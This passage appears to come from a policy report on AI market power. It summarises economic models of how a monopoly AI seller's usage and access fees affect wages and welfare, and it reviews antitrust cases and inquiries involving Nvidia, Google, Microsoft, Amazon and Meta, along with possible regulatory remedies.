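Double harm also depends on how easily nurses and assistants in the care homes can do each other's jobs. When AI fees rise, insurers sell less and let some skilled staff go. If every nurse needs a fixed number of assistants, skilled workers who move into care create jobs for unskilled ones and raise their pay, perhaps by enough to cancel the second loss. If nurses and assistants can easily replace each other, the assistants get little or no such benefit, and both groups' real wages fall. But if they were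 perfectly interchangeable, there would be no initial wage loss either, because clerks could move into care without pushing down pay. So double harm is most plausible between these extremes. It also requires people to spend a substantial share of their income on products made with AI, since otherwise the price increase would hardly affect them.

In a simpler version of the model, the country can sell everything it makes at fixed world prices, and double harm needs a more unusual pattern. AI must replace mostly unskilled workers when it is moderately cheap, then so many skilled workers when it is very cheap that firms again depend relatively heavily on unskilled ones. Athey and Scott Morton give a numerical example with three ways of making a product:

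| Method | Skilled labour | Unskilled labour | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Some AI | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Heavy use of AI | 0.15 | 0.45 | 3.50 |

If both kinds of labour cost 1 per unit, firms start using some AI when its price falls below about 0.333, and switch to heavy use below about 0.276. Double harm can occur just below the lower price, but unskilled wages recover if AI becomes much cheaper than that. The example proves that double harm is possible, but the narrow price range suggests that it is far from inevitable.

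### Usage fees and access fees

An AI company can charge for each use, as developers do when they sell tokens, or charge a fixed amount for access, such as a yearly licence. Both fees send money abroad. A usage fee also raises the cost of every unit a business customer produces. An access fee leaves unit costs unchanged, but fewer firms can afford to stay in business, so consumers have fewer products to choose from.

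Athey and Scott Morton combine these effects in a formula for the country's welfare with AI, W₁, compared with its welfare without AI, W₀:

W₁/W₀ = (m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)^(1 + α/(σ − 1))

Here m is the unit cost in the sector that can use AI, α is the share of income that people spend on that sector, and Y is national income. F is each firm's fixed cost at home, φ is the access fee, and σ is larger when customers switch more readily between firms' products. The formula's three parts represent cheaper production, lost variety and changes in income.

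In the insurance example, α is 0.3. Suppose σ is 2 and the seller charges no access fee. If AI costs $1, the country ends up worse off than before AI only if its income falls by more than about 21%. At $8, a fall of 3.5% is enough. Technology that makes firms more productive can therefore make a country poorer if most of the savings go to a foreign seller.

### The adoption frontier

Even a monopolist can't charge whatever it likes, because firms can return to human labour. The adoption frontier is the highest usage fee that firms will pay at each level of the access fee:

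highest usage fee = m × (F/(F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s

In this formula, m is the cost of making a unit without AI, at the wages paid once every other firm has adopted it, and s is the cost of the skilled labour that adopters still need. If clerks cost an insurer $10 per unit, the first insurer to adopt AI would pay up to $10 for it. Once all its rivals have adopted AI and wages have fallen, it could hire clerks for $8 per unit instead, so the monopolist could charge at most $8.

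The next table continues the illustration. Customers spend $24 million a year on insurance, each insurer's fixed cost at home is $100,000 a year, and σ is still 2. For simplicity, wages and total spending stay the same. Like the paper, the table leaves out the seller's own running costs.

| Yearly access fee | Highest usage fee | Cost per unit | Number of insurers | Seller's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
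| None | $8 | $12 | 120 | $8.0 million |
| $20,000 | $6 | $10 | 100 | $9.2 million |
| $50,000 | $4 | $8 | 80 | $10.0 million |
| $100,000 | $2 | $6 | 60 | $10.0 million |
| $200,000 | None | $4 | 40 | $8.0 million |

The seller earns most by charging both fees, because a high access fee drives customers out of business. In a standard monopoly model with a fixed number of customers, the seller would keep the usage fee low and take its profit through the access fee.

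Suppose the seller charges $4 per unit and $50,000 for access, and a regulator caps the usage fee at $2. The seller can double its access fee to $100,000 and still earn $10 million. Insurance gets cheaper, but the number of insurers falls from 80 to 60. By the paper's formulas, consumers lose exactly as much from the reduced variety as they gain from the lower prices. Someone who cares little about variety would still prefer the cap. If the regulator also held the access fee at $20,000, there would be 100 insurers, and the seller's revenue would fall to $6 million.

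The frontier implies that policies that help displaced workers can also let a monopolist charge more for AI. If training raised these workers' pay in other jobs, so that the clerks needed for a unit cost $9 instead of $8, the seller could raise its usage fee by $1. Training would still help the workers, but the monopolist would take some of the country's gain. Athey and Scott Morton therefore recommend combining such policies with lower AI prices, through competition or regulation.

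A single seller could also raise its fees to take much of any subsidy for firms that adopt AI. Firooz and colleagues calculate that a subsidy of about 3% of adopters' revenue would be best for society, but their model has many AI developers.

### Tucker on how AI companies make money

Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, was the discussant for Athey and Scott Morton's paper. In an interview on the Technology Policy Institute's *Monetizing AI* (2025), she described the fear of a "double whammy", in which workers lose their jobs and a monopolist charges so much for AI that nobody else benefits from it. She thinks this fear depends on a business model in which everyone pays a subscription whose price can keep rising.

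In the late 1990s, people worried that Microsoft would charge companies such as Disney heavily for a place on its browser's menu of "channels". Fewer companies could then have afforded to produce content, much as an access fee reduces the number of insurers. Instead the menu disappeared, advertising paid for much of the internet, and publishing became easier. If advertising also pays for AI, Tucker expects the effects on consumers to be more mixed than under a monopoly subscription, because some people dislike advertisements while others ignore them or find them useful. She acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how to fund generative AI with advertising.

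Tucker's objection applies more to consumer chatbots than to Athey and Scott Morton's model, which is about AI that businesses buy. Advertising is unlikely to fund the AI that an insurer uses to process claims. Tucker accepts that sales to businesses raise different questions, such as how much of a price rise firms pass on to their customers. Free chatbots also wouldn't restore the wages of people whose employers had replaced them with AI.

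### When a higher price might protect workers

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, consider an AI monopolist that cares about more than profit. A seller that wants only profit sets its price P so that

(P − c)/P = 1/ε

where c is the cost of supplying one more unit and ε is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 on the right with a number M that reflects the seller's motives. M is below 1 if the seller wants more people to benefit from AI, and can be above 1 if it wants to give workers time to adjust.

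They applied this rule to 525 American occupations, assuming for each that AI could do the work at half the cost of a person. The seller's markup over its running cost depends on what it values:

| What the seller values | Markup at first | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | About 32% | 50% |
| Profit and the total benefit to society | About 15% | 20% |
| Profit and a stable labour market | Above 32%, especially for low-paid work | 50% |
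| Profit, social welfare and a stable labour market | 33% for low-paid work, 15% for high-paid work | 20% |

If a worker costs $20 an hour and AI can do the same work for $10, a seller that wants only profit charges $13.20 at first. In this model the AI's work is interchangeable with the worker's, so her pay also falls to $13.20. If the seller charged $11.50, her pay would fall to that instead. A higher AI price therefore keeps her pay higher, unlike in Athey and Scott Morton's model, where firms replace either all their unskilled workers or none.

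The protection becomes less valuable as people change occupations. Lehr and Restrepo assume that 4% of the remaining workers leave an affected occupation each year, so about 82% are still there after five years and half after 17. As they leave, the AI faces less competition from people, so a seller that wants only profit raises its markup to 50%.

Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a socially minded monopolist should usually charge less than the profit-maximising price, with a possible exception in the very short run. High AI prices help low-paid workers but do little for the poorest households, many of which have no earnings. The average cashier's household is near the middle of the income distribution. A government that directly controlled the supply of AI and valued welfare and stability equally would start with a markup of 7% on AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and less than 1% on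 AI that replaces the highest-paid, and would eventually remove both. Lehr and Restrepo therefore oppose taxing a monopolist's AI to protect jobs, since its high price already limits how many workers it replaces.

Restrepo discloses that he belongs to Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Anthropic's interests are served by an argument against taxing AI, but not by one that a powerful AI company should give up profit. The results depend on how much the imagined company cares about each goal. In the main examples, it would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of benefit for society. A real company might announce the same goals and give up much less. If competing developers agreed to keep prices high to protect jobs, they would be fixing prices.

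### What data on prices and wages could show

These results are theoretical. Athey and Scott Morton use no data on what AI companies charge. Lehr and Restrepo use real American jobs and incomes from 2017 to 2021, but the AI in their calculations is hypothetical.

Prices in 2026 give little sign that a monopolist is charging all that employers would pay for routine work. OpenAI's releases showed that a much cheaper model can soon match a recent flagship, so a seller that charged nearly as much as human labour would lose customers. The most capable models cost much more, but their prices per token don't show how close they come to the cost of human labour. That depends on how many tokens a job takes and what a person would charge to do it.

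A better test of monopoly pricing is whether the price of AI follows the cost of computing or the wages of the people it replaces. Competition should keep the price close to the cost of computing, whereas a monopolist could charge a law firm more than a call centre for the same computing because lawyers earn more. In October 2025 Tucker observed that many companies were charging for queries based on the cost of answering them. Competition should produce this pattern, but she saw it as a sign that companies had not yet thought carefully about pricing.

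Average wages cannot settle the question, because they reflect everything else in the economy as well as AI. The studies of industrial robots cited earlier found different effects on jobs in America, Germany and Japan, so the first harm may depend on the country. To test for the second, researchers could track employers after a large increase in the price of AI. If employers rehired people, expensive AI would be protecting workers, as Lehr and Restrepo expect. If they kept the AI and raised their own prices, displaced workers would also suffer the second harm.

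## Whether competition authorities are acting in time

Researchers could measure what an AI monopoly did to prices and wages only after one had formed, so supporters of early action want authorities to act before then. Competition authorities have been studying AI companies since at least 2023. They have opened many inquiries but made few decisions, and their biggest pending decision is about a company that Nvidia has agreed to buy.

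### The joint statement and the FTC report

On 23 July 2024 the heads of the European Commission's competition arm, Britain's CMA, the US Justice Department's antitrust division and the FTC issued a joint statement on AI. They worried that a few companies might control chips, data centres and expertise, and that companies already dominant in digital markets might use their control of distribution to protect themselves from AI or to dominate it. They also saw a risk in "arrangements involving key players", meaning investments and partnerships like Microsoft's with OpenAI, which a large company might use to neutralise a future rival. PC Gamer's *US, UK, and EU finally come together to prevent AI monopoly* misread this phrase as a reference to collusion.

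The statement endorsed fair dealing, choice and interoperability, meaning that one company's products should work with another's. It gave nobody new powers, and PC Gamer was right to call it "just a principle". By the end of January 2025, three of the four officials who signed it had left their posts. The concerns they listed are still relevant, though, because most of the inquiries opened since then are about chips, distribution or deals between large companies and small ones.

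In January 2025, a year after the FTC ordered the companies to hand over information, its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received a share of the developers' revenue or profits, rights to be consulted on some decisions, and some exclusive rights. The developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services. The staff thought these terms might make it harder for developers to change cloud providers, leave other developers short of computing power and engineers, and give the cloud companies confidential information about their competitors.

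The FTC conducted this study under its power to gather information, and its staff did not decide whether any of the deals broke the law. Two Republican commissioners agreed to publish the study but dissented from part of it, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chair three days later. In December 2026, Bologa surveyed American inquiries and named Nvidia and the chip designer Arm, but none of the three partnerships. The terms that worried the staff have since grown in scale. Anthropic's current commitments to Amazon and Google are of the same kind and total hundreds of billions of dollars.

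Britain's Competition and Markets Authority took 15 months to decide that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI since 2019 but had never gained control of it, so there had been no change of control to review. The decision is weak evidence of whether the partnership was harmful, but it shows how a large company can gradually become important to a developer without taking any single step that the law treats as a purchase.

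### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face is a better test, because the authorities know about it in advance and have time to stop it. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers publish and download open-weight models, according to Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty* (2026). Its founders are French, and half of its employees work in Paris. In its announcement, Nvidia put the price at about $12.93 billion and said that more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. More than 200,000 companies use it to find, test, adapt and run AI.

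Estrada (2026) calculated that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue, and concluded that Nvidia is paying more for Hugging Face's central position in open-source AI than for its current business. That position has been valuable partly because Hugging Face was neutral. Its free software helps models run on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon, and all five companies invested in Hugging Face in 2023.

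Critics fear foreclosure, which Nvidia could attempt without removing any models from Hugging Face. Suppose a hospital wants to run an open-weight model and is choosing between Nvidia and AMD chips. Hugging Face could release its software for Nvidia chips on the day the model comes out and for AMD chips two months later. The "deploy" button could lead to a cloud service that uses Nvidia chips. Nvidia's Nemotron models could appear above rivals in search results. Nvidia might also learn from download records which competing models and chips were becoming popular before anyone else knew.

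Nvidia has a financial incentive to steer Hugging Face users toward its chips. The site's annual revenue equals the price of 5,000 accelerators at an illustrative $30,000 each, so Nvidia could lose all of the site's paying customers and still gain financially if steering users sold many more chips than that. But Nvidia also has a reason to keep the site popular, because people who run open-weight models need chips and mostly buy Nvidia's.

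Nvidia's ability to shut out rivals is less certain. A model is a set of files that its developer can publish elsewhere in an afternoon, and if Hugging Face openly mistreated AMD's customers, AMD could pay for a competing site. But it would be hard to change the habits of the 18 million people who look on Hugging Face first, or the many programs that fetch models from it automatically. Small delays for rivals and defaults that favor Nvidia are therefore a more realistic danger than outright exclusion, and they would be harder to prove.

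Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will remain open to every model builder and keep supporting other companies' clouds and chips, and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required" to build on the site or deploy models through it. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that this pledge will become the central issue in the reviews. The wording rules out requiring Nvidia chips but does not clearly stop Nvidia from making them the easiest choice. A promise in a company announcement is also much harder to enforce than a condition that an authority attaches to a deal.

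When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, China required it to make a binding promise to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions. The finding is weak evidence about whether Nvidia keeps its promises, because the regulator announced it during trade talks with the United States, and American export controls had stopped Nvidia from selling some of the products.

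The US Justice Department is asking the same questions as the critics. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), officials want to know whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. The report relies on two unnamed people. The department declined to comment on it but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. Inquiries into deals of this size are routine and are not findings of wrongdoing.

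Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, which gives the department several months to act. American law makes it fairly easy to act before a deal closes, because companies must report most deals worth more than about $134 million and wait before closing them, and this deal is almost a hundred times that size.

### The Run:ai judgment and Europe's turnover test

European merger law applies to deals mainly on the basis of turnover rather than price, and Hugging Face has very little turnover. At the exchange rate Euronews used, its yearly revenue is about €129 million, so it would fall short of the usual €250 million threshold even if all its customers were European. A second test requires at least two of the companies to have turnover of more than €100 million each in the EU, along with sales spread over several countries. Hugging Face would meet the €100 million requirement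 only if it earned more than three-quarters of its revenue in the EU.

The Commission can still review a smaller deal if a member state refers it, and a pending case will decide how far that power extends. In 2024 Nvidia agreed to pay about $700 million for Run:ai, an Israeli start-up with hardly any revenue, whose software shares the work of AI chips among many users. Italy's competition authority can demand notice of a deal below the normal thresholds if it sees a concrete risk to competition. It used this "call-in" power and then referred the case to the Commission, which accepted the request on 31 October and approved the purchase without conditions in December (EU Reporter, *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*).

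Nvidia sued anyway, making two arguments listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's notice of *Case T-15/25* (2025). It argues that the Commission had no right to accept a referral based on "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary" national powers. For this it relies on the *Illumina* judgment of September 2024, in which the EU's top court held that the Commission could not take referrals from countries that had no power of their own to review a deal. Italy did have such a power, so the judges must decide whether that is enough. Nvidia also argues that Italy requested the referral too late.

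The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, heard the case in March and is due to give its judgment on 16 December 2026. Bologa mistakenly expects the judgment from the European Court of Justice, to which the losing side can appeal on points of law. The judges will not decide whether buying Run:ai harmed competition, and Nvidia will keep the company whichever side wins.

Nvidia's complaint about uncertainty is reasonable. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright observed that companies cannot know "quickly and easily" whether an authority will call in a small deal. However, Boyce (2026) reported in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in* that the judges at the hearing asked why Nvidia had not challenged Italy's decision in the Italian courts.

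Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition commission, argued that call-in powers are good for business because countries have raised their ordinary reporting thresholds while introducing them. He expected new Irish thresholds to exempt about half of the roughly 100 mergers that companies had been reporting each year. He also warned that if the European Commission loses to Nvidia, several countries might have to review the same deal separately (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). In June 2026, nine EU countries had call-in powers and another twelve were preparing them, but nearly all of the nine except Italy had used theirs only once.

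Hugging Face's low turnover makes a review in Brussels less certain, but European authorities could still examine the deal. If the Commission wins the Run:ai case, Italy or another country could call in the deal and refer it to Brussels. A defeat would make that harder, but Germany and Austria can also review some deals priced above €400 million and €200 million respectively, provided the target does enough business there. Hugging Face probably has many German users, and a referral from Germany under its ordinary rules would avoid the main question in the Run:ai case. Britain has its own merger rules. Bologa reports that ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate, and that European regulators are already examining Nvidia's pledge.

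A review might not lead to action. The Open Markets Institute's *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition* criticised the approval of the Run:ai deal for letting Nvidia strengthen its dominance. But the Commission had looked for harm and found that customers had good alternatives to Run:ai's software. That argument would be much weaker for Hugging Face.

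A judgment on 9 September 2026 also gives the Commission more room to object. The General Court upheld the Commission's 2023 decision to stop Booking, which had 60% to 70% of Europe's online hotel-agency market, from buying the flight agency eTraveli. The two companies barely competed. According to *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm* (Schrepel, 2026), the court accepted that a gain of "a few tenths of a per cent" in market share can be enough if it helps to keep a dominant position in place. Schrepel considers the principle narrow, and Booking can still appeal. But the same reasoning might apply to a dominant chip designer that buys the place where its customers choose their models.

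### The Groq deal

A buyer can also avoid a merger review by licensing a company's technology and hiring its leaders instead of acquiring it. Groq, one of Nvidia's younger rivals, designed chips for running AI models quickly. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a licence to Groq's technology and hired its chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its chief operating officer, Sunny Madra. Groq remained legally independent. The companies did not submit the deal for a competition review, according to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*, and the Justice Department is investigating whether they chose this structure to avoid one.

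Enforcers face a legal difficulty because American reporting rules generally treat an exclusive licence as a purchase of assets, but not a non-exclusive one like Nvidia's. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* notes that they would have to argue that the arrangement functioned as a merger. The price supports that argument. Investors had valued the whole of Groq at $6.9 billion three months earlier, and Nvidia paid almost three times as much for a licence that other companies could in theory also buy and some employees who were free to leave.

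If the department proves that Nvidia should have reported the deal, the main penalty is a fine of about $53,000 a day. Over a year that comes to about $19 million, or 0.1 per cent of the $20 billion deal, which would hardly discourage a company from doing the same. PYMNTS, a business news site, cites a New York Times report that officials have reached no conclusion and are unlikely to try to reverse the deal. Even if they did, they could not order Ross and Madra to go back.

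Nvidia has since made a similar deal with the AI developer Poolside, paying $6 billion for a licence and hiring 109 of its staff. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal wrote to the Justice Department and the FTC about such deals. They cited Google's $2.4 billion agreement with the coding start-up Windsurf and Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, whose founder left to join Meta.

European authorities have been more willing to call these deals mergers. When Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, the CMA decided that Microsoft had in effect acquired a business, reviewed the deal and cleared it within a few months. The European Commission also considered it a merger, but after *Illumina* the countries that had referred the case withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped it. So merger law can cover a hiring-and-licensing deal if judges look at what changed hands rather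 than what the contract is called. The Groq case may show whether American law can do the same, but too late to preserve Groq as the rival it was.

### The Google search case

The US case against Google shows how long a monopoly case can take. The Justice Department and a group of states filed it on 20 October 2020. The trial began in September 2023, and on 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, mainly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default. Google spent $26.3 billion on such payments in 2021. Mehta held a hearing on remedies in spring 2025 and ruled on them on 2 September, almost five years after the case began.

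Generative AI changed the result. Mehta was cautious partly because chatbots were competing with Google and investors were putting enormous sums into the companies that made them. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default placement through non-exclusive contracts. He also ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies.

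Mehta then applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini assistant as well as its search engine, so that Google could not use the same methods to dominate AI. Nobody had shown that Gemini was dominant, and in 2025 it was well behind ChatGPT. Extending the ban was therefore pre-emptive, though it was done under a law from 1890. Mehta could do this only because Google had already broken that law in search, so he could not have imposed the same ban on OpenAI or Anthropic.

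Both sides can cite the ruling. Sceptics who trust new technology to displace dominant firms can point out that a harsher remedy in 2021 would have been designed for a market that was about to change. Supporters of early action can reply that Google kept its illegal contracts throughout the case and used the time and money to build Gemini. The ban on exclusive contracts also did not prevent a very large non-exclusive one in January 2026, when Apple chose Gemini models to support a new version of its assistant Siri.

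The case isn't over either. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the data sharing until its appeal is decided, and the government filed its own appeal in February.

### Current cases on cloud, search, messaging and chips

The European and British inquiries into cloud computing have moved slowly. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began studying the market in 2022 and referred it to the CMA a year later. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry group concluded that competition was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British customers' spending, and fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. The group also objected to Microsoft's terms for using its software on other companies' clouds. But after almost three years of work by two authorities, the group did not fix these problems directly and instead recommended that the CMA consider a further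 investigation, which could give the two companies strategic market status.

In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, although neither meets the Act's size thresholds for cloud services. Those thresholds count users, which works better for social networks than for cloud companies, where one contract with a bank may serve millions of people. Three years after the law took effect, the Commission also opened a broader study of whether the Act's rules suit cloud computing.

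Authorities can move much faster, as they did over chatbots on WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from WhatsApp's business service, leaving its own Meta AI as the only one there. Existing chatbots had until 15 January 2026 to leave. Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had added its assistant to WhatsApp, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms until the investigation ended. The same month, the Commission opened a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area, and in February it told Meta it intended to impose a similar order. Meta then offered to let rival chatbots back in for a fee.

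Such temporary orders are called interim measures. An authority can use them when it has good preliminary evidence of a violation and sees a risk of serious harm before the case ends. Meta argued that chatbots strained systems it had not designed for them, and that people could easily reach the chatbots elsewhere. A later decision may go in Meta's favor. But if the rivals had been gone for five years by the time they won the case, winning would have been little use to them.

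The Commission has two cases on Google and AI. In December 2025 it began investigating under Article 102 whether Google uses publishers' articles in its AI-written answers without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse. A newspaper that blocked Google from using its text might also disappear from the search results that bring it readers. In January 2026 the Commission began a second case, under the Digital Markets Act, to specify how Google must open Android features to competing AI services and share search data with rivals.

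Inquiries into Nvidia's ordinary business have produced less. French officials raided its offices in September 2023, and in July 2026 France's competition authority said the investigation was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). Fortune's *The government is reportedly investigating Nvidia for anticompetitive practices* (August 2024) reported that the US Justice Department was looking into rivals' complaints. That investigation, which covers how Nvidia sells its chips, including whether it pressured buyers, was still open in October 2026, according to Stan. Nobody outside the department knows whether it has taken so long because the evidence is complicated or because there isn't much of it.

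The FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm, a British company that licenses basic processor designs to most of the industry, uses its control of those designs unfairly. Arm has begun to compete in data-centre chips with the companies that depend on its designs. Nvidia had agreed to buy Arm in September 2020, and the FTC sued in December 2021 to stop the sale, fearing that Nvidia would use Arm's designs to hold back competitors. NVIDIA (2022) reported two months later that the parties had called off the sale because of regulatory obstacles. The FTC kept Arm independent, but Arm has since gained a similar motive by competing with its own customers.

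### How long each kind of action takes

The speed of these cases depends much more on the kind of legal action than on the country or the technology.

| Case | Kind of action | Began | First result that restrained the company | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's WhatsApp terms (Italy) | Interim measures | July 2025 | Order of December 2025 | 5 months |
| Nvidia and Arm (US) | Merger control | Deal of September 2020 | Lawsuit of December 2021; deal abandoned in February 2022 | 15 to 17 months |
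| Google's Android contracts (EU) | Abuse of dominance | April 2015 | Decision of July 2018 | 39 months |
| Google search (US) | Monopolisation | October 2020 | Remedies of September 2025 | 59 months |
| Nvidia's chip sales (France) | Abuse of dominance | Raid of September 2023 | None reported by July 2026 | More than 33 months |

Appeals can last longer than the cases themselves. The EU's top court upheld the Android decision and a €4.1 billion fine only in July 2026, as Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine* reported. The EU's case against Intel, over payments to computer makers that delayed or cancelled machines using AMD's chips, has lasted more than 25 years, according to Macfarlanes' *Intel saga may finally be at an end*. Intel has since appealed again. The actual delay is shorter than these totals suggest, because a company usually has to change its conduct when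 the decision is issued, even if it appeals. Google rewrote its European Android contracts in 2018, eight years before it lost its last appeal.

Even so, 39 months is a long time in AI. In about half that time, the original GPT-4 went from having no equal to having sixteen better rivals. The slow cases against Google and Nvidia are therefore the best evidence for acting early, particularly against exclusive contracts and pressure on customers, where authorities normally have to wait for the conduct and then prove its effects. The Groq deal supports early action for a different reason: an authority might not learn of a deal until the people it wanted to keep in competition have changed employers.

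Nvidia's failed purchase of Arm is evidence that authorities can act in time. The FTC challenged the deal under a 1914 law on the basis of predicted harm. Italy's order to Meta also shows that an authority with old powers can protect new AI companies within months if it is willing to act on incomplete evidence. The Justice Department has the same opportunity with Nvidia's Hugging Face deal. If it allows the deal and Nvidia later favours its own chips, the department will have judged badly, since it had the power and time to object.

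The cloud companies' stakes in AI developers are harder to count as evidence for either side. Authorities in three jurisdictions examined the stakes and left them in place, but those outcomes alone don't show whether the authorities were timid or were right to allow investments that helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI.

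## What regulators could do

Regulators have to choose remedies before they know whether AI will become a monopoly. Vipra and Korinek therefore recommend two kinds of action at once. Competition authorities would keep the market open to rivals, mainly by stopping developers from using mergers, exclusive contracts or below-cost prices to shut them out. Other regulators would set standards for the leading developers, much as they do for electricity companies. Authorities would not decide how many developers there should be, and the standards would still protect customers if training costs left room for only one.

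Gahntz looks for measures that would help in all or most of his four scenarios. He recommends requiring interoperability, making it easier to leave a cloud provider, using public procurement strategically, and attaching structural conditions to public spending on AI. Their value would vary a lot between scenarios. For example, the ability to change models quickly would help a bank greatly if several models were equally good, but hardly at all if only one could do its work. Easier cloud switching is the safest of these measures, because AI runs on rented computing in every scenario.

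### Stricter review of mergers and partnerships

An authority that reviews a merger can block it, approve it or attach conditions, such as a duty to keep supplying rivals. These powers can help prevent foreclosure and the loss of future competitors at any layer of the AI stack. Vipra and Korinek want authorities to ask whether a deal would raise rivals' costs or favour some downstream companies over others. They also want authorities to examine arrangements other than mergers. For example, OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put those companies' competitors at a disadvantage.

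Authorities already have most of the legal power they need, but they may not hear about a deal in time. Europe's turnover tests don't cover purchases of expensive start-ups with few sales, and American reporting rules generally don't cover non-exclusive licences like Nvidia's with Groq. Lawmakers could close both gaps by requiring companies to report any deal above a certain price, including a licence deal in which the buyer also hires senior staff. If a deal turns out to be harmless, having to report it burdens the companies far less than a ban would.

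Vipra and Korinek also propose restricting non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival. This would make such hiring easier. California already refuses to enforce these clauses, and the FTC tried to ban most of them nationwide in 2024, but a federal court struck the rule down. Letting engineers leave freely helps new companies form, but it also lets Nvidia hire them. Reviewing large payments between the companies would catch deals like Groq's without restricting ordinary job changes.

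Two companies fared differently after European authorities opposed their acquisition. Adobe abandoned its $20 billion purchase of the design-software company Figma in December 2023. Figma went public in 2025 and now competes with Adobe in AI design tools. Amazon gave up its purchase of iRobot, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners, in January 2024. iRobot cut about a third of its staff the same day, and in December 2025 it filed for bankruptcy under a plan to hand ownership to its Chinese manufacturer.

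iRobot's failure illustrates a real cost. Investors fund start-ups partly because a large company might buy them, so stricter review could leave fewer start-ups to protect. An authority can reduce this cost by objecting only to buyers that already dominate a related market. A small software company would still have plenty of possible buyers, but a frontier developer might have none, since hardly anyone else could pay for its next model.

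### Interoperability and easier switching

Regulators could address customer lock-in, mostly in cloud computing and AI assistants, with interoperability rules and with portability rules, which let customers take their data with them. Companies find it harder to overcharge customers who can leave easily.

Europe has gone furthest. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure under the Digital Markets Act, the first cloud services to be designated (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The companies have six months to comply and risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, according to Kirkwood's *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (2026). They must let customers move data continuously and in real time, and must not restrict switching between the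 software services available through their clouds. Google Cloud, with about 14% of the world market, has no such duties.

The European Commission announced a preliminary finding on 25 June, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The duties will take effect almost 19 months after its investigation began. That is slow for AI, but the cases against Google over Android and search took much longer. Legislators wrote few of the Act's other duties with cloud computing in mind, and the Commission is still studying how well the law fits it.

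A separate EU law, the Data Act, bans fees for switching cloud providers from January 2027. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) points out that moving an application is still the hard part. Suppose a hospital stores 100 terabytes with Amazon and would pay nine cents a gigabyte, or $9,000, to move it out. If its booking system depends on a database that only Amazon offers, rewriting the system might take three engineers a year and cost $450,000. Banning the fee would then remove only 2% of the cost of leaving. Portability rules also don't release a customer from a contract. Anthropic would still owe Amazon $110 billion even if it could move all its work elsewhere immediately.

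Vipra and Korinek use Open Banking as their model for interoperability. Since 2018 Britain's largest banks have had to let customers share their account data securely with other companies. About 15 million people and businesses were using the system by mid-2025, often through budgeting and payment apps, but the largest banks still held most current accounts. If AI follows the same pattern, interoperability will produce useful new services sooner than it displaces the leading AI companies.

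Software can do some of the switching between AI models automatically. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "judge" models grade other models on qualities such as accuracy and bias, and that a "router" use the grades to choose a model for each question. The router might send a legal question to a specialist model and a simple sum to a very cheap one. Several of the researchers work at Martian, which builds routers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. The owner of a popular router could also become a gatekeeper and favour developers that paid it. For this reason, Vipra and Korinek warn that a market leader should not control the infrastructure that makes products interoperable.

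Critics of interoperability rules worry that a common standard will freeze a technology that is still changing. This is a good argument against requiring every model to work the same way, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to let customers export their past conversations to another assistant.

### Equal access and bans on self-preferencing

Self-preferencing means that a company favors its own product over a rival's on a service both depend on. In AI, it matters most in distribution, because the owner of a phone operating system or app store can place its own assistant ahead of better ones.

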